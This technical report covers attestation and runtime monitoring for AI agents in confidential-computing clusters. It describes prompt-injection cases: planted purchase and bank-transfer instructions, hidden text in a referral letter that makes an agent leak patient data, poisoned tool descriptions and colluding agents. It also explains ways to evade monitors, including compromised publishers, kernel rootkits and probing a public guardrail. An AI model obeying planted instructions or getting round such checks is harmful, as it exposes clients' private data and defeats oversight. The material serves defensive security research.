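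On Hopper, the switches that connect the GPUs handle unencrypted data, so they must also be trustworthy. According to NVIDIA's announcement, Protected PCIe covers four switches as well as the eight GPUs, and attestation measures both. If each switch produces its own report, the sixteen-node mission needs 208 reports per round on Hopper instead of 144. Attestation can confirm the switches' configuration, but it can't stop somebody with physical access from tapping an unencrypted link. Blackwell is therefore the safer choice for records that must stay secret from the operator.

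If each model fits on one GPU, Hopper avoids the problem because the model sends nothing over NVLink. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe support for several confidential virtual machines on one node, each with one GPU. But with eight virtual machines per node, the mission would need 256 reports per round, half of them from processors.

### Between nodes and across racks

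NVLink encryption in an eight-GPU Blackwell node covers only traffic within the node. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, which describes a design for running containers inside confidential virtual machines, places network connections between applications outside the trust boundary and leaves applications to set up their own secure channels. So when the mission's orchestrator, workers and model servers send messages between nodes, they have to encrypt them inside the virtual machines, before the network card handles them.

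This is manageable for prompts and answers, which are small, but harder if one model spans several nodes. Large clusters normally use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory directly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks it. Data has to travel from the GPU to its node's processor, then to the other node's processor and on to the other GPU, passing through a bounce buffer at each end. The sixteen-node client would do better to keep each model within one node.

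A newer standard called TDISP may remove this detour. It lets a confidential virtual machine admit a PCIe device, such as a GPU or a network card, into its trust boundary. A companion standard called IDE encrypts the PCIe link. Both the processor and the GPU must support these standards, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. For direct transfers between nodes, the network card must support them too. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping on their platform.

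NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, extends the protected boundary from a node to a rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. That description leaves open how many attestation reports a rack produces, which could be anything from one combined report to more than a hundred separate ones. A combined report would be easier to handle, but the client would still need individual results to identify a failed device. NVIDIA uses NVLink inside the rack and InfiniBand or Ethernet to connect it to the rest of the data centre. Unless NVIDIA documents protection for those outside links, a client should encrypt traffic between racks as it would between nodes.

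### What confidential mode costs

A commonly quoted throughput loss from confidential computing on the H100 is 4 to 8%. Tests on Blackwell in 2026 found both much lower and much higher losses, depending mainly on the software and on how the model is split across GPUs. Asad and Grunseid compared runs on one machine with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential computing was on. NVIDIA tested a server with B300s. Both tests used Intel TDX and came from companies with an interest in the technology. In the table, a token is a short piece of text, typically part of a word.

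| Model and workload | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Throughput loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 256-token answers | 1 B200 | 1 to 32 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 4 B200s | 32 | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 8 B200s | 32 | 2.8 to 3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |
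| MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 8 B200s | 32 | 14.4% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024-token prompts | HGX B300 server | 4 to 256 | 2.0 to 7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192-token prompts | HGX B300 server | 4 to 256 | 1.0 to 3.6% | NVIDIA |

NVIDIA's headline claim is 98% of normal performance. Only two of its fourteen test settings reached that level.

In confidential mode, calculations run at almost full speed. The delays come from communication, starting with the instructions that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test with the serving program vLLM, the processor sent about 185 instructions for every step of text generation, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Throughput fell by a third. Software can reduce this delay by recording a long series of instructions and sending them together.

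The 34 to 39% loss occurs instead because the GPU in confidential mode has to wait while the serving software copies each new token back to the processor. Normally, the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. A patch that moves the copying to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss, although one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%. A client should ask whether the provider's serving software includes this patch, since it can matter far more than the choice of GPU.

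Software can't eliminate the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured 11 to 18% less bandwidth for direct transfers between GPUs. For operations that combine results from all the GPUs, their table lists a loss of 10%, but the speeds beside it imply losses of about 16% and 13%. How much this slows a model depends on how often its GPUs exchange data. They exchange the most while the model processes the prompt, so a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

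Agents may therefore do worse than the headline figures suggest, because they often read a long document and reply with a short tool call. Asad and Grunseid tested prompts of up to 32,000 tokens with 256-token answers. When two GPUs shared the attention layers of MiniMax-M2.7, which relate tokens to one another, the loss rose from 9.0% at 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. When each GPU ran the attention layers of Qwen3.5-397B on its own, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. The models and the number of GPUs also differed, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that the second way of splitting a model is better.

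If GPU speed limited the whole mission, a 3% loss would add about two hours to 72 hours of work, and a 14.4% loss would add about twelve. Encrypting traffic between nodes would add more time, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much.

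## Detecting changes to the software after it has started

Because a launch measurement is only a fingerprint of the software's initial state, as *SoK* (2022), a survey of TEE hardware, puts it, a later attack leaves it unchanged. An attack on one worker node in the sixteen-node mission might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The node starts, and the processor records launch measurement M. |
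| 09:01 | The verifier finds M among its reference values, and the key server releases the key to the records. |
| 10:00 | The worker opens a malformed document. The document exploits a bug in the worker's file reader and gives an attacker control of the program. |
| 10:05 | The worker decrypts more records, and the attacker copies them. |
| 11:00 | The verifier requests a new report with a new nonce. The report is genuine and recent, contains M, and passes. |

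The verifier checked the software at 09:01, but the software had changed by the time it used the key at 10:05. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Requesting the report more often doesn't close the gap, because every report contains M. The client needs runtime evidence, which shows what has happened inside the TEE since it started. Most ways of collecting it depend on the operating system's kernel, which a capable intruder will try to take over.

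### Registers that software can only extend

On Intel TDX, the four runtime registers can record later changes. Linux has presented them as files since version 6.16, according to Linux kernel documentation (2025). Reading a file returns the register's value, and writing to it extends the register. Extending means hashing the old value together with the new event:

new = H(old || event)

Here H is the hash function SHA-384, and || means that the two values are joined end to end. The event is usually itself a hash, for example of a program that the node is about to run. Suppose a register starts at r₀, which is 48 zero bytes, and the node loads a document reader with hash a and then a plug-in with hash b:

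r₁ = H(r₀ || a)

r₂ = H(r₁ || b)

An intruder who wants to hide the plug-in has to return the register to r₁. No command sets a register directly, so the intruder would need an event x for which H(r₂ || x) = r₁, and nobody knows how to find one if the hash function is sound. The register's value also depends on the order of events, so loading the plug-in first would give a different value, H(H(r₀ || b) || a).

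The verifier can't tell from the final value which events produced it, so the node also keeps a log and sends it with the report. The verifier repeats the calculation from r₀ using the log. If the result is r₂, nobody has removed, altered or reordered an entry, and the verifier can compare a and b with its reference values.

A register reflects only what software records in it. In the 10:00 attack the worker loads no new program, so the register stays the same. If an attacker does load a malicious module, the kernel needs to record it before running it, because a module that runs first can prevent the entry. Once made, the entry survives even if the module then takes over the kernel.

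AMD's reports have no runtime registers, so an AMD node needs a substitute such as a virtual TPM, a software version of the Trusted Platform Module. As *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes, a virtual TPM gives each virtual machine its own set of extendable registers. But a client who distrusts the operator can't rely on these registers if the hypervisor controls them. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) reported that Google's hypervisor managed the virtual TPM for its machines using plain SEV, an earlier version of AMD's technology.

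SEV-SNP divides a virtual machine into four privilege levels, of which VMPL0 is the highest. A small program called the SVSM can run at VMPL0, with the operating system below it at VMPL2. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, even a compromised kernel then can't read or change the SVSM's memory. *The Road to Trust* (2024) describes SVSM-vTPM, which uses these levels to isolate the virtual TPM from the operating system. Some deployments leave out the SVSM and run the operating system at VMPL0. This is simpler, but an attacker who exploits the kernel then has the highest privilege in the virtual machine.

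### Logs of programs and files

On Linux, the entries in these registers usually come from the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which dates from 2004. IMA hashes programs, shared libraries and kernel modules before they run, adds each hash to a log and extends a TPM register. It starts before the kernel loads any modules or runs any application, according to *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017). Intel has since adapted it to TDX. An intruder who downloads a program to a node and runs it will normally leave an entry that matches no reference value.

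IMA doesn't detect code that an attacker injects into a program that is already running, so it would miss the 10:00 attack. Spina and colleagues also say it works best for compiled programs and files that don't change, and may not capture scripts loaded on the fly or code generated at run time. This is a bigger problem for agents than for most software, since an agent may write a Python script and run it seconds later. IMA records the Python interpreter, which has the same hash whatever script it runs. Researchers have extended IMA to measure text files, but nobody can have a reference value in advance for a script the agent writes while running. The verifier could use the log to see afterwards what the agent ran, but not to decide whether to accept it.

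The log is only as reliable as the kernel that writes it. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews two decades of improvements to IMA and finds that they still depend on a correct kernel. A malicious storage device can also bypass IMA, according to work cited in *The Road to Trust*, and in a rented data centre the operator supplies the storage. Such a device could return the approved file when the kernel hashes it and a different one when the kernel reads the file again to run it.

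MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) includes a similar swap, in which an attacker replaces a program after it is measured but before it runs. The paper proposes tying the approved image's hash to the client's secure session. That seems insufficient, because the hash is taken before the swap. A stronger defence is for the virtual machine to check every block it reads from the disk against a tree of hashes whose root is covered by the launch measurement. The virtual machine can then detect when the operator's device returns a different file.

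### Checks of kernel memory

A rootkit is malicious code that hides in the kernel. It might alter the system-call table, the list of addresses the kernel uses to handle requests from programs, so that a list of running processes omits the intruder's. The change is in memory, so it adds no entry to IMA's log. A checker can catch it by hashing the table and comparing that hash with one taken at start-up. Spina and colleagues propose the same test for the table the kernel uses to handle hardware interrupts, a comparison of loaded modules with an approved list, and a deeper check that the kernel's data structures are still consistent with one another.

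An intruder who controls the kernel could make it misreport its own memory, so the checker should run somewhere the kernel can't reach. This approach predates confidential computing. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes HyperSentry, which checked a hypervisor through management channels isolated from it. For virtual machines, the hypervisor traditionally did the checking. As *RealmEye* (2026) points out, this requires a trusted hypervisor, but a confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the hypervisor can't read it.

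The 00SEVen system gets around this on AMD by putting the checker at VMPL0. At a remote client's request, the checker reads memory directly to list the running processes and test the system-call table. *PS-UIE* (2026) applies the same separation to executable files outside the kernel. The approach depends on AMD's privilege levels. According to *RealmEye*, it doesn't carry over to CCA, Arm's equivalent of SEV-SNP, which previously had no such checker.

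The checker depends on the code at VMPL0 and on a correct map of where the kernel keeps its data. It can also miss a rootkit that doesn't change the tables. Linux has debugging features (kprobes and ftrace) that let a privileged program attach its own code, called hooks, to kernel functions. Spina and colleagues warn that an attacker can use these features without altering either table or the module list. They want thorough checkers to list all active hooks, and other checkers to disclose that they don't. Periodic checks also miss a change that the intruder reverses before the next check, and they miss the 10:00 attack because the attacker hasn't changed the kernel.

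### Tracing events

Event tracing is the most likely to catch that attack. A Linux feature called eBPF runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a connection opening. A monitor can compare these events with a list of what the worker should be doing. If the attacker's code opens a command shell or contacts an unlisted address, the monitor can report it or block the connection.

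Li and colleagues built a monitor that uses eBPF on each node. It detected 75% of the attacks in their tests by checking events against declared limits, and 100% when they added patterns from known attacks. The team implemented the four types of attack itself, so these results are weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect an attacker who has studied it.

Such an attacker would try to stay within the limits. Spina and colleagues note that this kind of monitoring doesn't inspect the contents of permitted connections. A worker allowed to use an outside search service could leak a patient's record in search queries, one line at a time. MITRE also excludes attacks that change only a program's data, such as the flag that marks a user as an administrator, because they don't trigger the monitored events.

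Tracing relies on the kernel more directly than IMA does, because the tracing programs run inside it. An intruder who controls the kernel could switch them off or feed the monitor false events. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't start with administrator rights on the cluster. This assumption is reasonable if a document has misled an agent, but not if an attacker has gone on to exploit the kernel. The next section covers evidence about an agent's prompts and actions.

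### MITRE's three layers

The draft framework by Spina and colleagues combines these methods with ordinary attestation. It sorts the evidence into three layers, each with its own verdict:

| Layer | What it checks | Main evidence | When | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the TEE is genuine and its firmware acceptable | Hardware reports | Mainly at start-up | Pass, fail |
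| Image | Whether the loaded software is the approved software | Hashes and signatures of software images, IMA's start-up log | At start-up and when containers change | Pass, fail |
| Runtime | Whether the kernel is intact and the software behaves as expected | Kernel memory checks, later IMA entries, traced events | At regular intervals | Pass, alert, fail |

If any layer fails, the whole node fails and loses its access to keys. An alert leaves access in place and lets operators log unusual behaviour while they work out what is normal. If an intruder is already active during this period, the profile of normal behaviour could include the intruder's activity.

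A layer that is switched off does not affect the overall verdict. In the example, a node that uses only the platform and image layers can therefore report an overall pass at 11:00, even though nothing on it has checked for the attack. The draft requires each node to disclose which layers are active, and a client should read this disclosure before relying on a pass.

The draft also takes the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring tools from the "platform vendor", and doesn't let the customer override them, so that a rogue employee of the customer can't approve a doctored kernel. But if the platform vendor is also the data-centre operator, the rule lets the party that the client distrusts decide which software to approve. The client in the sixteen-node mission should insist on values from its own builds or from an independent supplier.

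The framework is still a proposal. According to MITRE's project page, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, comments on version 0.9.6 are due by 31 August 2026 and a revision will follow. MITRE's partners have an interest in wider use of runtime evidence, since Fr0ntierX develops products for confidential computing and Invary develops products for kernel checking. According to the threat model, the defences have not yet been tested against a working implementation.

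### The split verifier

Normally a node sends its evidence to a verifier somewhere else. Keylime, an open-source system, does this continuously, checking signed TPM reports against reference values, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains. Spina and colleagues move most of the work into the node, in what they call a split verifier:

1. A measurement gatherer inside the TEE collects the raw data.
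2. An appraiser, inside the TEE or at a higher privilege level of the same virtual machine, compares the data with the reference values and reaches a verdict.
3. A publisher signs the verdict and sends it out.
4. The client's "enterprise validator", which is the relying party, acts on the verdict, for example by withdrawing a key.

They give three reasons. The first is privacy, because raw evidence includes the layout of kernel memory and the list of running processes, which would help an attacker. The second is bandwidth, because a kernel check may examine gigabytes of memory. If each of the sixteen nodes sent one gigabyte a minute, they would send about 69 terabytes in 72 hours. The third is integrity, because the TEE protects the appraiser from interference.

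The bandwidth argument is convincing for kernel memory, but much less convincing for hardware reports and IMA logs, which are far smaller and which Keylime already sends out. Privacy matters most when someone other than the client runs the outside verifier. If the client runs it, the node can encrypt the evidence so that only the client can read it. The integrity argument holds against the operator. But the split verifier also moves the appraiser from a separate machine to the same virtual machine as the software it checks, where an intruder in that software can reach the appraiser more easily.

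### The lying publisher problem

The client sees only what the publisher sends. Spina and colleagues consider what happens if an attacker takes over the publisher and uses it to suppress a failure, repeat an old pass or alter evidence. They call this the lying publisher problem and propose three defences:

- The publisher forwards evidence signed with the TEE's keys, which it doesn't have, so it can't forge that evidence.
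- The validator expects a signed message within a set time and treats the node as untrusted if none arrives.
- Verdicts also go into a transparency log, so a mismatch between the log and the publisher's messages would expose the lie.

Each message also carries a number that must be higher than the last, so the validator would reject an old passing result if it were sent again. According to MITRE's threat model, no cryptography can force a compromised publisher to report a breach. If the publisher sends nothing within the time limit, that counts as a failure.

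These defences could work if the attacker controls only the publisher, but the draft leaves some gaps. The publisher signs the status in each message with its own key, and the draft lists no separate key for the appraiser, so a compromised publisher could sign a new "pass" with the next number. To prevent this, the appraiser should sign each verdict with its own key, and the validator should check that signature. The draft also doesn't specify which component writes to the public log. If the publisher does, it can write the same false status there. One passage also relies on the publisher to announce a failure when a node goes silent. A compromised publisher could withhold that announcement, so the client has to run its own timer.

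Suppose that at 10:10 the attacker exploits a second bug and takes over the kernel. The draft allows the appraiser to run in a container beside the agent. Containers on one machine share a kernel, which can read and change the memory of all of them. The TEE's encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects memory from the hypervisor, not from the virtual machine's own kernel. The attacker can copy the signing keys or make the appraiser always return a pass.

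All three defences then fail. The false verdicts have valid signatures and rising numbers, arrive on time, and match the public log. The attacker can even request genuine new hardware reports, which still contain M. Giving the appraiser its own key doesn't help, because the kernel can read that key too. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that a tampered appraiser could sign false passes "with full authority". They suggest including a hash of its policy settings in the evidence, but in this case the compromised kernel would supply the hash.

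If the attacker ran a new program at 10:08 to exploit the kernel, IMA would have recorded it while the kernel was still sound. On TDX, if IMA extends a runtime register, the kernel can't erase that entry. A verifier outside the node would then see a program it didn't recognise, or a log that no longer matched the register. But if only a verdict leaves the node, the corrupted appraiser can hide this evidence. The split verifier therefore shouldn't replace outside checking of small evidence such as the IMA log.

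The draft also allows the appraiser to run at VMPL0, where the defences are much stronger. The kernel can't read the appraiser's key or change its code, and if the attacker blocks the appraiser's messages, the client's timer runs out. The appraiser's own reading of kernel memory is still reliable, but new IMA entries and traced events are not, since they come from the compromised kernel. The appraiser could also miss an attack that leaves the structures it checks unchanged.

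A pass from an appraiser at VMPL0 is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass from one in a container. On AMD nodes, the client should run the appraiser at VMPL0, keep its signing key there, and confirm from the launch measurement that the right code was loaded at that level. The client should also have every node send its IMA log and signed register values to a verifier outside the data centre. On nodes without a separate privilege level, that log may be the only runtime evidence that a compromised kernel can't rewrite without detection.

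## Evidence about the agent itself: model, prompt, tools and policy

An agent can do the wrong thing even when every program on its node is intact. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, which describes the Omega platform, reports tests in which a user asked an agent to buy a guitar and an attacker had planted a sentence instructing it always to buy guitars in pairs. Attacks of this type, which trick an agent into repeating a legitimate action, left the code and the model unchanged and succeeded 90% of the time when nothing restricted the agent's tool calls.

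A conventional program's code determines what it does, but a language model's next action also depends on its weights (the numbers that training produced), its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of its tools, its memory and whatever text it has just read. These all reach the node as data, and a launch measurement may cover none of them. Most systems also choose each word partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to different actions.

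Hashing helps with some of these inputs much more than with others:

| Input or output | When to hash it | What the hash is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code, model weights, fine-tuning files | Before the run | Comparison with an approved version |
| System prompt, tool descriptions, policy | Before the run | Comparison with an approved version |
| Memory | Before the run, then after each change | Detecting edits and deletions |
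| Documents, tool results, messages from other agents | Only during the run | Showing later what the agent read |
| Tool calls, answers, code the agent writes | Only during the run | Showing later what the agent did |
| A model or tool on someone else's server | Not usefully | The client sees only the replies |
| Whether an action serves the client's purpose | Never | There is no file to hash |

The verifier usually has no reference value for anything that exists only during the run. It can store the hash and use it later to show that nobody altered the record, but the hash can't help it decide whether a web page or an email is safe to read. The IETF draft *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) aims to produce this kind of evidence by recording agents' conversations for auditors to check later. Its goals include detecting unauthorised tool calls and mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its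 actions.

### From a file of weights to a hardware report

The processor doesn't hash a model's weights itself. It measures a small program that does. On each node of the sixteen-node mission, the steps could be as follows:

1. The client puts a loader program in the virtual machine's launch image, so the launch measurement covers it.
2. The loader copies the weights, system prompt, tool descriptions and policy into protected memory and hashes each copy.
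3. The loader compares the hashes with a list in its own code and stops if any differ. Alternatively, it adds them to a runtime register or the report's free field and leaves the comparison to the verifier.
4. The loader starts the agent from the copies it hashed, without reading the operator's disk again.

With a built-in list, the launch measurement is enough to show which model and prompt the loader will accept. But changing one word of the prompt requires building a new image and calculating a new reference value. Reporting the hashes is more practical for prompts that change often.

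A developer who wants to keep a prompt secret can publish only its hash. Anyone who guesses the exact wording can still confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add a long random value to the prompt before hashing it.

Tools are harder to verify. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server sends the agent a written description of each tool, which the model reads as part of its input. A malicious server can hide instructions in that description. A hash can reveal whether the description has changed since the client approved it, but the server can put the instructions in its responses instead. Verifying what code the server runs requires a separate attestation report from the server's own TEE.

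### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

Omega applies this chain to a whole group of agents. It runs them all in one confidential virtual machine, because giving each agent its own would be slow and wasteful. Each machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD host can run only about 500 of them. Omega separates the agents using AMD's virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). A small trusted monitor with a virtual TPM runs at VMPL0, the platform software and the orchestrator run at VMPL1, and the agents and language models run at VMPL2. The orchestrator, which starts agents and enforces policy, is an ordinary program rather than an agent.

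The agents have no direct access to the network or the disk. They have to send every message through the platform, so Omega can check what they do in one place.

Omega calls its method differential attestation, because each new report measures only what has changed. It has three phases:

1. **Platform initialisation.** The processor measures the monitor at launch. The monitor then loads the virtual firmware, which loads the platform's kernel. Omega records the hashes of both in the virtual TPM and compares them with reference values stored in the monitor. If either differs, start-up stops. The platform also attests the GPU and opens an encrypted session with it.
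2. **Platform attestation.** The user sends a nonce. Omega returns a processor report whose free field covers the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of a new public key. The user checks the evidence and uses the public key to agree on an encryption key. This happens once.
3. **Agent execution.** The user sends a request, a policy and another nonce. The first time an application runs, Omega fetches its code, model, fine-tuning files and developer's policy from a registry, hashes them and stores the hashes in protected memory. When the agent finishes, Omega hashes the request, the user's policy and the result. It combines the new hashes with the stored ones in a report to the user.

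Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting the request and result added about 0.2 seconds. Repeating every step for each of 1,000 requests would take about seven hours, while attesting the platform, model and agent only once would bring the total under four minutes. Larger models take longer to hash. If the 15.6 seconds refers to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Omega's main tests, a 400-billion-parameter model at the same precision would need about 13 minutes, unless the software hashed parts of the file in parallel.

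The time saved depends on trusting Omega's software. The processor signs a report in the second phase, but software assembles the report in the third, partly from hashes it computed earlier. If an intruder altered the model in memory after the first request, the stored hash would still match. The paper assumes that components stay sound once Omega has validated them.

The team used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that a user who accepts one of these reports has a result from a genuine Omega instance. The proof assumes that the hardware's attestation works, and it covers the protocol's design rather than the code. The team tested a prototype that lacked two central parts of the design, the privilege levels and the measured start-up. They estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to an agent's running time. Even without these parts,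 and excluding hashing time, Omega was on average 36% slower than ordinary containers and 7% slower than ordinary virtual machines.

### Omega's policies

A hash can identify a policy, but the policy matters only if something enforces it. Omega's orchestrator checks each tool call and each message between agents against rules such as "this agent may contact only these servers" or "this agent may call the purchase tool once". Each check took about 40 milliseconds.

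The team tried five types of prompt injection. Without a policy, the attacks succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time. With a policy, none succeeded, but blocking one type depended on the user. In that attack, a planted instruction raised the amount of a bank transfer, and the policy asked the user to confirm the transfer. A user who clicked "yes" without reading the amount would have let the altered transfer through. The team chose the attacks and wrote a policy for each, so the results show that the enforcement works, but not that a client would think of the right rules in advance.

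Blocking a bad call doesn't get the agent back to its task. The team measured how often three models made the correct tool call:

| Model | No planted instruction | Planted instruction, no policy | Planted instruction, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

A policy's hash can match the approved version even when the policy is wrong. For example, a limit on the number of calls to a tool never takes effect if the policy's author misspells the tool's name.

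*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* lists model attestation as its defence against backdoored models, but attestation helps only if the approved model has no backdoor.

### Proof-of-Guardrail: showing that a filter ran

Omega gives the user hashes of the agent's components, but a developer may not want outsiders to examine the agent's prompt or code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a way for such developers to prove just that a particular safety filter, or guardrail, was running when the agent answered.

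The developer first starts a TEE containing an open-source wrapper program with the guardrail inside. The hardware measures the wrapper, and only then does the developer load the private agent. The wrapper handles all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. For each answer, it requests a report whose free field contains:

d = H(x, r)

Here x is the user's message, r is the answer and H is a hash function. The user compares the launch measurement with that of the public wrapper, then recalculates d. The report identifies the filter and the answer but not the agent.

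The team built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification caught all 10 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, all 100 to alter the report and all 100 to alter the answer. In the version for the chat service Telegram, however, the hash covers only the answer, so an attested "yes, that's safe" could have been the reply to a different question.

The paper gives the average slowdown as 34%, but the four measurements in its table range from 25% to 38%, with a mean of about 30%. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The Amazon machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a basic machine that could run the same agent without a TEE. The difference is mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory.

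The paper warns against presenting any of this as proof that the agent is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in the tests. The guardrail has to be public, so a dishonest developer can experiment with it in private until harmful answers get past. An agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also find a way around the wrapper. The paper suggests letting the developer load only non-executable material, such as prompts, after launch. An agent that writes its own programs would then need to run them elsewhere.

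The Amazon version wouldn't suit the sixteen-node client, because it relies on the cloud provider's hypervisor to measure the code correctly. Running the same design on Intel TDX would avoid that reliance. The agent in the tests also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, so the attestation report shows which service the wrapper contacts but gives no evidence about the weights that produced the answer.

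### TRACE: hardware evidence and software claims in one record

Omega and Proof-of-Guardrail each have their own report format. A common format would let a client read evidence from several suppliers, but work on such a format for agents is recent. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), still a draft for public review, gained controls for AI workloads only in March 2026. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) followed in June.

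The Linux Foundation (2026), which will oversee TRACE, says the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed the specification with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute before contributing it. Most of these organisations sell confidential-computing products or the hardware behind them. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many people use it. The announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but according to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the foundation's and OPAQUE's statements no longer mention the coalition.

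The project page, TRACE (2026), gives an example record for a payments agent. The fields have very different origins:

| Field | Where the value comes from | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The processor | Which software the TEE started with |
| Build details | The build service | How somebody built the software |
| Model name and weights hash | Software, or the model's supplier | Which model the record claims the agent used |
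| Policy hash and enforcement mode | Software | Which rules the software says it enforced |
| Data classification | Software | The label somebody gave the data |
| Hash of the tool transcript, number of calls | Software | Whether a transcript has changed since the software hashed it |
| Verdict | The verifier | Whether the evidence met the verifier's policy |
| Log entry | A public log | Where someone registered the record |

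Of these values, only the launch measurement comes directly from hardware. The other fields may still be trustworthy if the launch measurement identifies software that fills them in correctly and the signing key belongs to that software. The example includes a public key but doesn't show how the key is tied to the processor's report. A client would need to see that link before treating the software's claims as hardware-backed.

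Some of the fields can't be checked independently, although the project page describes each one as "independently verifiable". Nobody can recalculate the label "confidential", and a client can check the transcript's hash only if it has the transcript. The example also includes a weights hash for one of Anthropic's Claude models, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic doesn't publish those weights. There is no field for the system prompt, although a developer could perhaps include the prompt in the policy file.

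The example also contains inconsistent dates. Its issue time, given in seconds since 1970, corresponds to 23 June 2025, but its log entry is dated 23 June 2026. The error is harmless in a sample, but it shows a limit of signatures, since signing a record does not check that its dates are correct.

### AEGIS: comparing actions with declared limits

AEGIS, a monitor that Li and colleagues built for computing clusters, tracks what an agent does, whereas the systems above mainly identify what went into the agent. They call its records "behavioral attestation". Before a job starts, someone declares its limits: which files the agent may read, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may use, how much data it may send and whether it may share data with other agents. A language model can draft these limits from a description of the task, though Li and colleagues recommend human review for sensitive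 work.

A daemon (a background program) on each node then records the agent's file access, network connections and program launches. Every second it signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the limits. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents. For example, it raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, because the two could be passing data that neither is allowed to send out alone. AEGIS can slow the job, cut its file access, suspend it or end it, depending on how serious the violation is.

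The team tested four attacks on the working system:

| Attack | How it works | Data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | A data file contains hidden instructions | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | Another user's job leaves instructions in a temporary folder | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions | 519 bytes |
| Coordinated agents | One agent leaves data for another to send out | 503 bytes |

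AEGIS detected all four attacks in every trial, after about half a second. In the first three, the attacker had probably finished before the alarm, because the amounts leaked match the entire payloads in the team's separate simulations. Even a small leak can matter, since an encryption key can be as short as 32 bytes.

In the simulations, declared limits caught three of the four attacks (75%). Adding signatures of known malicious instructions also caught the fourth, the compromised tool, which raised the rate to 100%, but an attacker can often avoid a signature by rewording the instruction. On the working system, the same type of attack also broke the limits on files and outgoing data, so the miss in the simulation may reflect how the team built it more than a general weakness of limits. Removing any other specialised check also let exactly one attack through, and a policy that checked only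 file paths caught none.

Other defences did worse in the same simulations. Monitoring network traffic, auditing files and strict sandboxing each caught two attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but with so few actions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

A software daemon, rather than a processor, signs this evidence. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the daemon and the cluster's job scheduler are trustworthy, and that the defender controls the cluster. In the sixteen-node mission, however, the operator controls the scheduler and could replace a daemon running on the host. The client could instead put the daemon in each virtual machine's launch image and run the central verifier itself. The hardware report would then identify the daemon, and the daemon's evidence about the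 agent could be trusted as long as the kernel it runs on was not compromised.

### A prompt injection on a fully attested node

Twenty hours into the mission, a worker agent opens a referral letter from the client's records. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up each patient's name and diagnosis in the medical literature before writing a summary. The task requires an outside literature search, so the worker is allowed to use one. It follows the instruction and sends the names and diagnoses to the search company.

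The client has set up every check described so far:

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Processor report | Launch image, firmware and settings | Pass |
| GPU reports | Firmware, driver and confidential mode | Pass |
| IMA log and kernel checks | New programs and changes to the kernel | Pass |
| Hashes of weights, prompt, tool descriptions and policy | Approved versions | Pass |
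| Policy on tool calls | Whether the agent may use this tool and server | Pass |
| AEGIS limits | Files, addresses and volume of data | Pass, unless the queries exceed the data limit |

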